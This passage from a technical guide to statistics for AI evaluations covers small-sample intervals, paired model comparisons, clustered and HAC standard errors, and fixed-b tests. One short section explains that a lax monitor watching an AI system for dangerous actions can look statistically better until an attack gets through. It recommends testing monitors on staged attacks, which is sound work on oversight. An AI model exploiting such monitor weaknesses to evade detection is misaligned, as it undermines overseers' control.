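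*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a UK AI Security Institute tool that stops an evaluation once its estimate is precise enough. By default, it stops when a 97% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is less than 5 points wide. In nine trials, each planned with about 200 items and 10 attempts per item, it would have cut the number of runs by between 57% and 97% while barely changing the scores.

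An estimate near zero can look precise because a rare success has not happened yet. When the estimated rate falls below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop. A limit of 5 points is still too coarse for the invented suite, because the rate of concern there is also 5%.

The stopping rule also lacks the guarantee that a confidence sequence provides. The nine trials compared each shortened run with its own full run, so they show that stopping early changed the score little, but not that either score was close to the true value. In a separate simulation with moderate differences between items, Pilditch found that nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. An evaluator who uses such a rule to support an absence claim should first simulate it on suites with a known rate near the margin and count how often it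 stops with the wrong answer.

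## Intervals for one task with few items

In outcome C, one task has four successes on its five items, and 33 of the other 39 tasks have none. An evaluator estimating the success rate of a single task has only its five results. The correlation that widened the error bars for the whole suite matters less here, because the items share the task's success rate, which is what the evaluator wants to estimate. The evaluator can reasonably treat the five results as independent unless some of the items are near-copies of each other. But five results leave the rate very uncertain, and the most common interval formula understates that uncertainty.

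### Why the usual interval fails

The standard error in the usual interval (the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors) depends on the observed rate. With 0 successes in 5 attempts, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though five failures don't prove that the system can never succeed. With 4 successes in 5 attempts, the standard error is 17.9 points and the interval runs from 45% to 115%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

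An estimate that is too low by chance also has a standard error that is too small. If a task's true rate is 5%, there is a 77% chance of no successes on five items, and the interval then misses the true rate, so its actual coverage is 23%. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's *t*-distribution, a common correction for small samples, doesn't help at 0 of 5, because the standard error is zero.

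Many textbooks allow the usual interval only when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5. A five-item task can never meet that condition, and a test with a true rate of 5% needs at least 100 items. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) proved in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that even when the condition is met, the coverage of a 95% interval can fall to 87.5% or lower, however large the sample.

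### The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval avoids using the observed rate in the standard error. The evaluator takes each candidate rate *p*, calculates the standard error √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) that it implies, and keeps *p* if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For *x* successes on *n* items, solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the limits

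(*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which *x* or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which *x* or more would have that probability. After 0 successes in 5 trials, the upper limit solves (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.025, which gives 52%, and the lower limit is zero. The interval's coverage is never below 95%.

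The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the rate before seeing any data. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, the updated distribution after *x* successes on *n* items is the beta distribution Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. This is called the beta-binomial model. The Clopper-Pearson limits are the 2.5th percentile of Beta(*x*, *n* − *x* + 1) and the 97.5th percentile of Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x*). Both limits of the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior fall inside these.

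| Interval | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0% to 0% | 45% to 115% |
| Wilson | 0% to 43% | 38% to 96% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 52% | 28% to 99% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.4% to 46% | 36% to 96% |

For the task with four successes, all three alternative intervals lie far above the 5% rate of concern, but none corrects for the evaluator having picked the highest of 40 scores. For a task with no successes, even the narrowest interval includes a rate of 43%.

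The differences between the upper limits matter for an absence claim. A system with a true rate of 44% would fail all five items 5.5% of the time, and the Wilson interval would then wrongly exclude that rate. A 95% interval should be too low only about 2.5% of the time. The Wilson interval offsets this by being too high less often, but that doesn't help a regulator worried about misses. Clopper-Pearson limits each kind of error to 2.5%, so it is the safer choice when only one of the limits matters.

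### The simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova

To compare such methods, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and they repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They calculated intervals at 100 nominal levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

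For a single model with independent items, the usual interval undercovered at every size. Its best coverage was 92.5%, with 100 items. An exact calculation with the same uniform spread of true rates gives coverage of about 77% with 10 items, 64% with 5 and 50% with 3. The plain bootstrap, which resamples the observed items with replacement, also undercovered. If all five results are failures, every resample contains only failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width too. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal levels throughout, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

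Three of the other four settings involved clustered items or two models.

| Setting | Coverage too low in small samples | Coverage near or above nominal |
|---|---|---|
| One model, independent items | Usual, bootstrap | Wilson, Bayesian, Clopper-Pearson |
| One model, clustered items | Usual, bootstrap, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian with a rate for each cluster |
| Two models, separate items | Usual | Bayesian, Fisher's exact test |
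| Two models, same items | Usual, bootstrap | Bayesian, paired or unpaired |

In the clustered setting, each task had its own rate, scattered around the overall rate that the interval was supposed to contain. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson failed because they assume independent items, and correcting the standard errors for clustering did not fix the usual interval in small samples. The simulated clustering was strong, since the distribution chosen for the scatter gives half of the data sets an intraclass correlation above about 0.59. The failures would be milder in a suite whose items are less alike.

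For two models tested on separate items, the paper looked at both the difference between their success rates and the odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of success by the other's. Fisher's exact test guarantees coverage for the odds ratio, but with three items per model, 43.5% of its intervals were infinitely wide.

The last setting used the F1 score, which accounts for both a classifier's false alarms and its misses and is not a simple average of item results. The bootstrap intervals again contained the true value less often than their nominal level, while the Bayesian intervals' coverage stayed close to nominal.

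### The objection about priors

A Bayesian interval depends on its prior, which critics say can be an arbitrary choice. Bowyer and colleagues reply that a uniform prior adds little information, so the benchmark results largely determine the interval. A prior based on real expectations about a model could narrow the interval, but would bias it if those expectations were wrong.

The main simulations also favoured the Bayesian interval, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. When the two match, a 95% Bayesian interval must have an average coverage of exactly 95%, so its success there was guaranteed. Further simulations therefore drew the true rates from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%, while the analysis kept the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but their coverage generally did not fall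 below that of the usual interval. Tests at fixed true rates of 50%, 80% and 95% gave similar results. Because these methods treat successes and failures symmetrically, the results for 95% also apply to 5%.

The simulations don't show how well the intervals perform at rates below 5%, the range relevant to many claims of absence. Coverage averaged over all rates can be high even when it is very poor in a narrow range. With five items, we can check every possible outcome exactly.

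| True rate | Usual | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1% | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| 3.5% | 16% | 84% | 99% | 84% |
| 5% | 23% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| 50% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 94% |

When the true rate is 0.3%, the Bayesian interval never contains it, because the interval's lower limit is at least 0.4%, even when all five items are failures. Rates this close to 0% or 100% make up less than 1% of the uniform distribution, so they barely affect average coverage. Setting the lower limit to zero when there are no successes fixes the problem at low rates. Brown and colleagues do this for the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval whose prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%.

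Coverage dips at 3.5% for a different reason. A system with that rate has a 15% chance of exactly one success, and after one success the Wilson interval starts at 3.6% and the Bayesian one at 4.3%, so both miss the true rate. Brown and colleagues show that the Wilson interval's coverage dips to about 84% in this way at any sample size, though the dip occurs at rates closer to zero as the sample grows. Their modified version replaces the lower limit after one success with about 0.05/*n*, which is 1% for five items. This version or Clopper-Pearson is a better choice for a presence claim based on a single success.

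In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested the same methods at twelve fixed true rates from 2% to 98%. The table shows the average coverage, the coverage with 15 items, and the lowest coverage across all combinations of rate and sample size.

| Interval | Average coverage | With 15 items | Lowest | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 18 points |
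| Bootstrap | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 18 points |
| Wilson | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 21 points |
| Jeffreys | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 20 points |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 21 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 23 points |

Arawjo also drew small samples from the results of real benchmarks and treated each full benchmark's average as the true value. With 15 items, the usual interval contained the true value 85% of the time, and the Wilson interval contained it 96% of the time.

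Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for general use, and Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on guaranteed coverage, but insisting on it is sensible for safety claims. In Arawjo's tests, Clopper-Pearson intervals were only about 10% wider than Wilson's on average. No formula makes five items informative, and Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15.

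### Why a test on five items cannot have a size of 5%

Five items can produce only six different counts of successes, so a test can have only a few possible sizes. When the null rate is 5%, the largest available size that is at most 5% is 2.3%, given by the two-successes rule.

Because of these jumps, adding an item can make a test worse. With seven items, the two-successes rule has a size of 4.4% and detects a true rate of 20% with a probability of 42%. With eight items, the rule's size rises to 5.7%, so the evaluator must require three successes, which lowers the size to 0.6% and the power to 20%. It is worth calculating the size and power of each possible rule before choosing the number of items.

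A randomized test can have a false positive rate of exactly 5%. With five items, the evaluator would always reject the null at two or more successes. At one success, the evaluator would use a random number to reject it with 13% probability. Few people would accept a release decision that depended on a random number unrelated to the system.

The same jumps make the coverage of intervals erratic, even in large samples. Brown and colleagues calculated that for a true rate of 0.5%, the usual interval has coverage of 94.5% with 591 items but only 79.2% with 592. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 items and 91.9% with 40. The coverage of better intervals also fluctuates, though less, so a simulation at one rate and one sample size can make a method look better or worse than it is.

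### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models attempt the same items, the evaluator should compare them item by item, so that item difficulty largely cancels out. Suppose that model A succeeds on 30 of 100 items and model B on 20. If the evaluator knows only these totals, the standard error of the difference is √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100), or 6.1 points, and the usual interval for the difference runs from −2 to 22 points. If the evaluator also knows that both models succeeded on 18 items, only A on 12 and only B on 2, the standard error falls to 3.6 points and the interval becomes 3 to 17 points, which excludes zero.

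If only A succeeds on *b* of the *n* items and only B succeeds on *c*, the observed difference in success rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its variance is approximately ((*b* + *c*)/*n* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*²)/*n*. If the models tend to succeed on different items, this paired variance can be larger than the unpaired one, but it still gives the right error bars.

This formula has the same weakness in small samples as the usual interval for one model. If the models agree on every item, it gives a difference of zero with no uncertainty. The Bonett-Price interval corrects this by adding one to both *b* and *c* and two to *n* before applying the formula. In Arawjo's simulations, which included very lopsided comparisons, its coverage averaged 98% and never fell below 92%. The paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues averaged 97% with a minimum of 89%, and the plain bootstrap averaged 78% with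 a minimum of 1%. The Bonett-Price interval gave fewer false positives than the Bayesian method (1.2% against 2.3%) but detected real differences slightly less often (20% against 24%).

The standard hypothesis test here is McNemar's, which uses only the items on which the models disagree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. The exact version is conservative because its test statistic is discrete, so Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the simulations, the mid-p version raised power from 28% to 33% and the average false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.9%. However, its highest false positive rate in any single scenario was 7.7%, compared with 5.3% for the exact version.

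The same methods apply to one model before and after a change. Suppose the developer in outcome C adds a safeguard and reruns the task that had four successes. Three of the four successes become failures, and the other two items keep their results. The usual paired interval for the drop, 17 to 103 points, makes the evidence that the safeguard works look stronger than it is. If the safeguard had no effect, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25. The Bonett-Price interval runs from a rise of 11 points to a drop of 97.

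Even if the safeguard had turned five successes into five failures, the exact p-value would be 0.0625. A two-sided exact test at the 5% level needs at least six items to change in the same direction, so no result on a five-item task can be significant. The mid-p version would give 0.031 if all five items changed this way, but 0.0625 if only four did. To show that the safeguard works on this task, the developer would need to write more items and run them with and without the safeguard.

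## Standard errors for correlated results: clustering and HAC

A claim about the whole suite uses all 200 results, which can depend on each other in two ways. Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, whatever order the evaluator runs them in, and clustered standard errors allow for this. Results collected close together in time also tend to be similar, and the similarity fades as the gap between them grows. Heteroskedasticity- and autocorrelation-consistent (HAC) standard errors allow for this second kind of dependence. (Heteroskedasticity means unequal variances, and autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values.) Both methods leave the estimate unchanged and adjust only its error bars, which tend to be too narrow when data are scarce.

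### Which safety results have an order

The items of most suites have no meaningful order, but three kinds of safety data do.

The first is forecasting. Suppose that each week a system predicts whether an event will happen in the next four weeks. Consecutive predictions share three of their four weeks, so one surprise can make four predictions in a row wrong. *Black-Mamba* (2026), which compares two ways of updating a forecasting model, uses a HAC standard error for this reason.

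Training checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, are also ordered, and each one develops from the last, so their scores are correlated. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) describes a contest to design benchmarks for early training, with checkpoints from the first 200 billion tokens. The contest rewards benchmarks whose scores are strongly autocorrelated, since a smooth curve suggests little noise. But an evaluator testing whether a behaviour became more common during training has to separate the trend from the fluctuations around it. If those fluctuations are autocorrelated, 20 checkpoints provide less evidence of a trend than 20 independent measurements would.

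Deployment logs are ordered and grouped. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) treats each user as a cluster. It allows one user's questions to depend on each other in any way, including through their order, but assumes that different users are independent. Clustering by user is therefore enough when there are many users, but it fails if something affects everyone at once, such as a model update or a jailbreak that spreads online. In that case, the evaluator can average the results for each day and treat the daily averages as a time series.

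*When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) compares classifiers on overlapping windows of data recorded in separate sessions. Its HAC formula multiplies together only results from the same session, after subtracting that session's average so that a difficult session doesn't look like correlation over time. The resulting error bars apply to the recorded sessions, and a claim about new sessions would also have to include the variation between sessions.

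### The clustered standard error

The formula that Miller recommends for evaluations starts from the residuals, the differences between each item's score and the suite average. If *s*ᵢ꜀ is the score on item *i* of task *c*, *s̄* is the average and *n* is the number of items, then

SE = (1/*n*) × √( Σ꜀ ( Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ꜀ − *s̄*) )² )

The evaluator adds up the residuals within each task, squares each task's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by *n*. If successes are scattered at random, positive and negative residuals in a task mostly cancel. If a task's items succeed or fail together, their residuals have the same sign and add up to a large total, which increases the standard error.

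In outcome C, the average is 5%, so the expected number of successes in a five-item task is 0.25. The task with four successes has a total residual of 3.75, which contributes 14.06 after squaring. The six tasks with one success contribute 0.56 each, and the 33 tasks with none contribute 0.06 each. The sum is 19.5, and 72% of it comes from the task with four successes. This sum gives a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 1.5 from the ordinary formula.

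Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages, so a ratio of 1.88 between clustered and unclustered standard errors implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. RACE-H groups its questions by passage, but clustering hardly changes its standard error. An evaluator therefore can't predict the size of the correction from knowing only that a suite has groups.

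To compare two models on the same items, the evaluator replaces each score in the formula with the difference between the two models' scores. This combines the benefit of pairing with the correction for clustering.

The evaluator must also choose what counts as a cluster. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, which is whatever the benchmark's designers sampled independently. If they chose passages and then wrote several questions about each, the passage is the cluster. In a safety suite, two tasks may share a simulated network or a source document, so the right cluster may be larger than the task.

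### Why few clusters make it too small

Miller's formula assumes many clusters, and the benchmarks in the table have at least 250. With few, it goes wrong in two ways.

First, the estimated variance is biased downwards. The evaluator measures residuals from the suite average, which is calculated from the same tasks, so the residuals are slightly too small. For *G* tasks of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (*G* − 1)/*G* of the true variance. The estimate is therefore 2.5% too low with 40 tasks and 20% too low with five.

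Second, the estimate is noisy, because a suite with five tasks gives only five numbers from which to estimate the variance between tasks. Sometimes the estimate is far too low, and a chance difference then looks significant. The usual multiplier of 1.96 doesn't account for this.

To correct these problems, the evaluator multiplies the variance by *G*/(*G* − 1) and replaces 1.96 with the critical value from Student's *t*-distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom. If task averages are normally distributed and tasks are the same size, the corrected test rejects a true null hypothesis exactly 5% of the time. The table shows what happens without these corrections, and the single multiplier equivalent to both.

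| Tasks | Size of a nominal 5% test using 1.96 | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 3.10 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.38 |
| 20 | 7% | 2.15 |
| 40 | 6% | 2.05 |

For outcome C, the repaired interval runs from 0.5% to 9.5%. The ordinary one runs from 2.0% to 8.0%.

However, pass-or-fail results at low rates are far from normally distributed, and the repairs can fail for them. Suppose 5% of tasks succeed and all five items of a task always give the same result. There is a 13% chance that all 40 tasks fail. The clustered standard error is then zero, as in outcome A, so no multiplier can widen the interval.

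UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, the documentation for the evaluation software Inspect, describes both kinds of interval. Inspect's default confidence interval uses the *t*-distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. For pass-or-fail scores, *Scoring Metrics* instead recommends the Wilson interval, with an effective sample size calculated from the clustered standard error. In outcome C, the effective sample size is 95, and the Wilson interval runs from 2.1% to 11.4%. Its higher upper limit matters to anyone claiming that the rate is low. In outcome A, the standard error is zero, so it gives no usable effective sample size.

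### Unequal tasks and CR2

Large tasks make the downward bias worse, because a task with many items pulls the average towards its own results, which shrinks its residuals. The CR2 correction, which Bell and McCaffrey proposed in 2002, enlarges each task's residuals to compensate. For a simple average, it divides each task's squared residual total by one minus the task's share of the items. In the invented suite, every task has a share of 1/40, so CR2 multiplies each squared total by 40/39. If one task held half the items, CR2 would double that task's squared total. A stronger variant, CR3, is equivalent to recalculating the average with each task left out in turn.

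When tasks differ in size, CR2 removes the bias exactly only if the results are independent and have equal variances, and such results don't need clustering. CR2 is still an improvement when the results are correlated. Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, derive the bias of the standard estimators for more general correlations. This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*G*, and their proposed correction leaves a bias proportional to 1/*G*².

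The simulations tested the methods on 2,000 observations in 50 equal-sized clusters. The null hypothesis was that a regression slope was zero, and the strength of correlation within clusters varied across simulations.

| Variance estimate | Size of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|
| Standard clustered | 4.7% to 7.3% |
| CR2 | 4.5% to 6.7% |
| CR3 | 4.4% to 6.0% |
| Pesaran and Xie's correction | 4.5% to 5.7% |

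The first three rows already use *t* critical values. The new correction also adjusts the degrees of freedom, and with very few clusters it can produce a negative variance.

Counting clusters can mislead when one of them dominates. Pesaran and Xie also use an effective number of clusters, which is lower when clusters are unequal. Suppose there are ten tasks, one with 50 items and the others with five each. If results within a task are almost perfectly correlated, the effective number is about 1.2, so the evaluator is in practice measuring one task. Giving each task equal weight would help, though it changes what the evaluator is estimating.

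MacKinnon (2025), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, says that we cannot know when there are enough clusters for a reliable test, because other features of the data matter too. Qiu notes that CR2 and similar corrections still depend on the clusters in the sample, so they cannot replace pilot data when a suite has only one cluster. Resampling methods such as the wild cluster bootstrap often do better with few clusters, but they also depend on the clusters in the sample.

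### The Newey-West formula

The most common HAC estimator comes from Newey and West (1987). For results *x*₁ to *x*_T in time order, with average *x̄*, the evaluator first calculates the autocovariance at each lag *j*, which measures how strongly results *j* steps apart move together:

γ̂ⱼ = (1/*T*) × Σₜ (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊ⱼ − *x̄*)

The evaluator then combines these into the long-run variance:

σ̂² = γ̂₀ + 2 × Σⱼ (1 − *j*/(*L* + 1)) γ̂ⱼ, for *j* from 1 to *L*

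The standard error of the average is √(σ̂²/*T*).

The first term, γ̂₀, is the variance of a single result. The sum adds the covariances between results at different times, and the factor of 2 is there because each pair contributes twice to the variance of a total. *L* is the number of lags included. The term in brackets is the Bartlett weight, which falls linearly as the lag grows. With three lags, the weights are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and longer lags get zero weight.

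Using all lags at full weight would always give a variance estimate of zero, because deviations from the sample mean sum to zero. Using only the first few lags at full weight avoids this but can give a negative estimate, which the Bartlett weights prevent.

A common rule sets *L* to 4(*T*/100)^(2/9), rounded down, as in *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors* (2026). This gives 3 lags for 75 results and 6 for 1,000. *Prediction-powered inference for time series across space* (2026) uses an automatic version that estimates how quickly the autocovariances fade and includes more lags if they fade slowly.

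### How much variance the formula misses

Suppose neighbouring results have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. The true variance of the average is then 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3 times what it would be for independent results. The next table shows how much of this variance the Newey-West formula includes with three lags, even when the exact autocorrelations are known.

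| Lag | Autocorrelation | Weight | Amount included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 4 and above | 0.125 in total | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.531 |

The formula gives 1 + 2 × 0.531, or about 2.06, instead of 3. Most of the shortfall comes from the reduced weights, not the missing lags. The standard error is 83% of its correct size, so a nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time. Ignoring the autocorrelation would raise that rate to 26%.

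More lags reduce this bias. For 75 results with these autocorrelations, the automatic rule would choose four lags, which would lower the rejection rate to 9%. Eleven lags would lower it to 6.5%. But these figures assume that the evaluator knows the autocorrelations. 75 results give only rough estimates of them, so each extra lag adds noise to the standard error.

Knowing how long the dependence lasts doesn't solve the problem either. *Black-Mamba* sets the number of lags to the forecast horizon minus one, because forecasts further apart than that don't overlap. If the horizon is four weeks and each forecast's error is the sum of four independent weekly surprises, the autocorrelations are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the true factor is 4. Three lags cover the entire overlap, but the Bartlett weights reduce the factor to 2.75. By coincidence, that is the same fraction of the true factor as in the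 first example, so the test again rejects about 10% of the time.

### Why HAC is the wrong tool for a list of items

If an evaluator applied the Newey-West formula to the invented suite's 200 results, the answer would depend on the order in which they were listed. Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.5, so the correct variance factor is 3. The usual rule gives four lags for 200 results. If each task's items are listed together, the formula gives an average factor of 2.2, and a 5% test rejects about 9% of the time. If the list is shuffled, neighbours rarely come from the same task, so the factor falls to 1.04 and the rejection rate rises to 25%.

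Newey-West gives too small a standard error even for the sorted list. Vossler (2009), in *Analyzing repeated-game economics experiments*, explains why this happens in experiments with repeated decisions. If some people are consistently more generous than others, each person's first and last decisions are as closely related as two consecutive ones. Newey-West weights shrink with distance, so they understate this shared effect. Items in a task share its difficulty in the same way, so the first and fifth are as closely related as the first and second. The clustered formula gives every pair within a task full weight.

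### Fixed-b critical values

The usual justification for comparing a HAC test statistic with 1.96 is that the estimated variance converges to the true variance as the sample grows without limit and the lags become a negligible share of it. In a series of 75 results with 11 lags, the lags are not negligible and the variance estimate is still noisy.

Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005) worked out what happens if the lags remain a fixed share of the sample as it grows. They call this share *b*, the bandwidth divided by the number of results, where the bandwidth is one more than the number of lags. The variance estimate then stays random even in a very large sample, and the test statistic follows a wider distribution than the normal. For a two-sided 5% test with Bartlett weights, the critical value is approximately

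1.96 + 2.9694*b* + 0.4160*b*² − 0.5324*b*³

With 75 results and a bandwidth of 12, *b* is 0.16 and the critical value is 2.44. This larger critical value accounts for uncertainty in the standard error, so an effect must be larger to count as significant. Replacing the normal distribution with the *t*-distribution when there are few clusters serves the same purpose.

Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, present software for comparing two forecasters and test how well such methods work. They simulated a series and two forecasters, one that always predicted zero and one that predicted the average of recent values. They designed the simulation so that both were equally accurate in the long run. A 5% test should therefore find a significant difference 5% of the time. The table gives the rejection rates over 5,000 runs of each setting, for 75 observations and three forecast horizons.

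| Bandwidth | Critical values | Horizon 1 | Horizon 3 | Horizon 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Normal | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.127 |
| 12 | Normal | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.118 |
| 12 | Fixed-b | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.052 |

Widening the bandwidth without changing the critical values made the test worse at the two shorter horizons, because the extra noise outweighed the reduction in bias. The wide bandwidth worked only with fixed-b critical values, except with 1,000 observations, where the wide test with normal critical values also rejected about 5% of the time and the fixed-b test was slightly too cautious at about 4%. In a second design with a different pattern of correlation, the fixed-b test rejected between 5.3% and 6.8% of the time with 1,000 observations, so its size is not always exact.

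Higher critical values make real differences harder to detect, but the normal critical values detect more of them only because they are too low, which also causes the false alarms. When Shin and Schor set the critical values so that both wide-bandwidth tests had a size of exactly 5%, the two tests had identical power because they use the same test statistic. With 75 observations, they detected a real difference only 7% to 13% of the time, compared with 63% to 81% with 1,000.

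*ForeComp* also includes a method that needs no lags. It divides the series into a few long blocks, averages each block and applies an ordinary *t*-test to the averages, in effect treating each block as a cluster. With five blocks and 75 observations, it rejected 4.5% to 5.5% of the time in the first design. The drawback is lower power in long series, 34% to 57% with 1,000 observations.

### What this does to a claimed trend or difference

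Suppose an auditor measures how often a deployed system breaks a rule in each of 75 weeks, and the average is three ordinary standard errors above the rate the developer reported. If the weeks were independent, the p-value would be 0.003. If the weekly rates have the autocorrelation from the earlier example, the Newey-West formula with three lags typically reduces the test statistic from 3 to 2.09, which is still significant (p = 0.04). With the correct variance, the statistic would be 1.73, which is not significant (p = 0.08). The fixed-b test would typically give 1.84, below the 2.44 it requires for significance.

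A claimed trend over the 75 weeks has nearly the same problem, because a run of high weeks near the end can tilt a fitted line just as it can raise an average. The HAC correction changes the standard error but not the slope, so the graph looks equally convincing with or without it.

The risk of a false alarm grows when a developer monitors many behaviours. With 20 independent measures and no real changes, tests with a true size of 5% have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If the true size is 10%, the chance is 88%.

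In an example from economics, Shin and Schor compared professional forecasts of US economic growth with a simple rule that predicts no change, over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. All three standard tests found the professionals significantly better, but none of the four alternatives did. The fixed-b statistic was 2.26, which would pass the normal threshold, but with a bandwidth of 9 the threshold is about 2.64. The fixed-b test would have been significant with a bandwidth of 1, 2 or 3, so an analyst who tried several could have reported either conclusion. The evaluator should therefore choose the bandwidth before seeing the results. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-b answer when the methods disagree, although with so little power a non-significant result is no evidence that the two forecasters are equally good.

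### Logs in which failures are rare

Fixed-b critical values don't help when almost all the information comes from a few rare events. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) studies forecasters who give a range that should nearly always contain the outcome. The usual score rewards narrow ranges and heavily penalizes misses. Until a miss occurs, the forecaster with narrower ranges scores slightly better every day. This difference hardly varies, so its estimated standard error is tiny and it appears highly significant. In one set of simulations with 99% ranges and 250 days, the forecaster with narrower ranges tested as significantly better in 12% of samples.

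Coelho concludes that the effective sample size is the number of misses, not the number of days. The usual small-sample corrections do not remove the problem, but one form of bootstrap largely does. On data from seven stock indices, 18.4% of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious model.

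The same could happen with two monitors that watch an AI system for dangerous actions. If each false alarm does a little harm and each missed attack does a lot, the laxer monitor will look better every day until an attack gets through. Thousands of days without an attack can make its advantage statistically significant without testing whether it catches attacks. The evaluator would learn more by running both monitors on staged attacks.

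### How much of the evidence comes from AI

The evidence on the false positive rates of HAC tests comes from econometrics. Shin and Schor simulated economic forecasts, Coelho used simulations and stock prices, and the fixed-b theory was developed for economic time series. The mathematics applies to any series with the same correlations, but the strength of the correlations in checkpoint scores or deployment logs has to be measured separately. Most of the work on CR2 and related estimators also comes from econometrics.

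The evidence on clustering is more direct because Miller and Qiu each measured its effect on real language-model benchmarks. Qiu's results with ten templates show that the few-cluster problem also occurs in AI evaluations.

Correcting for a small number of clusters does not always change the conclusion. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) tested language models on 22 tasks and clustered its standard errors by task. A wild cluster bootstrap raised the p-value of its main result ninefold, from 0.0002 to 0.0018, but the result remained clearly significant. A similar increase might make a result with an initial p-value of 0.03 nonsignificant.

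The choice of clusters can matter more than the correction. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. When the questions were treated as independent, the data could not distinguish the models in four of the nine pairs. Random clusters gave the same result, as they should. Splitting each subject in half to make 28 clusters left five pairs indistinguishable, and clustering the questions by four levels of difficulty left all nine indistinguishable.

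The difficulty groups had a median intraclass correlation of only 0.019, but each contained about 3,000 questions, so the design effect was about 58. The same correlation would barely change the error bars in a five-item task. Difficulty levels are also a poor choice of cluster, because nobody sampled the four levels from a larger population, and a new version of the test would include easy and hard questions again. The choice is less clear for subjects, which are clusters only if the claim extends beyond the 14 in the test.

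Evaluators with ordered data can check the size of a HAC test. A function in *ForeComp* fits a model of the autocorrelation to the user's series, simulates many series with no true difference, and reports how far the rejection rate is from 5% at each bandwidth. It was built for economic forecasts but would work equally well on the weekly difference between two AI systems' scores.

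## Bootstrap intervals and how to calibrate them

The clustered and HAC formulas give standard errors for averages. Other summaries of a suite, such as pass@*k*, the F1 score or the median task's rate, have no convenient standard-error formula. The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. The evaluator treats the observed results as a stand-in for the population, draws many new samples from them and measures how much the statistic varies across those samples.

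1. Choose the unit to resample, such as the item or the task.
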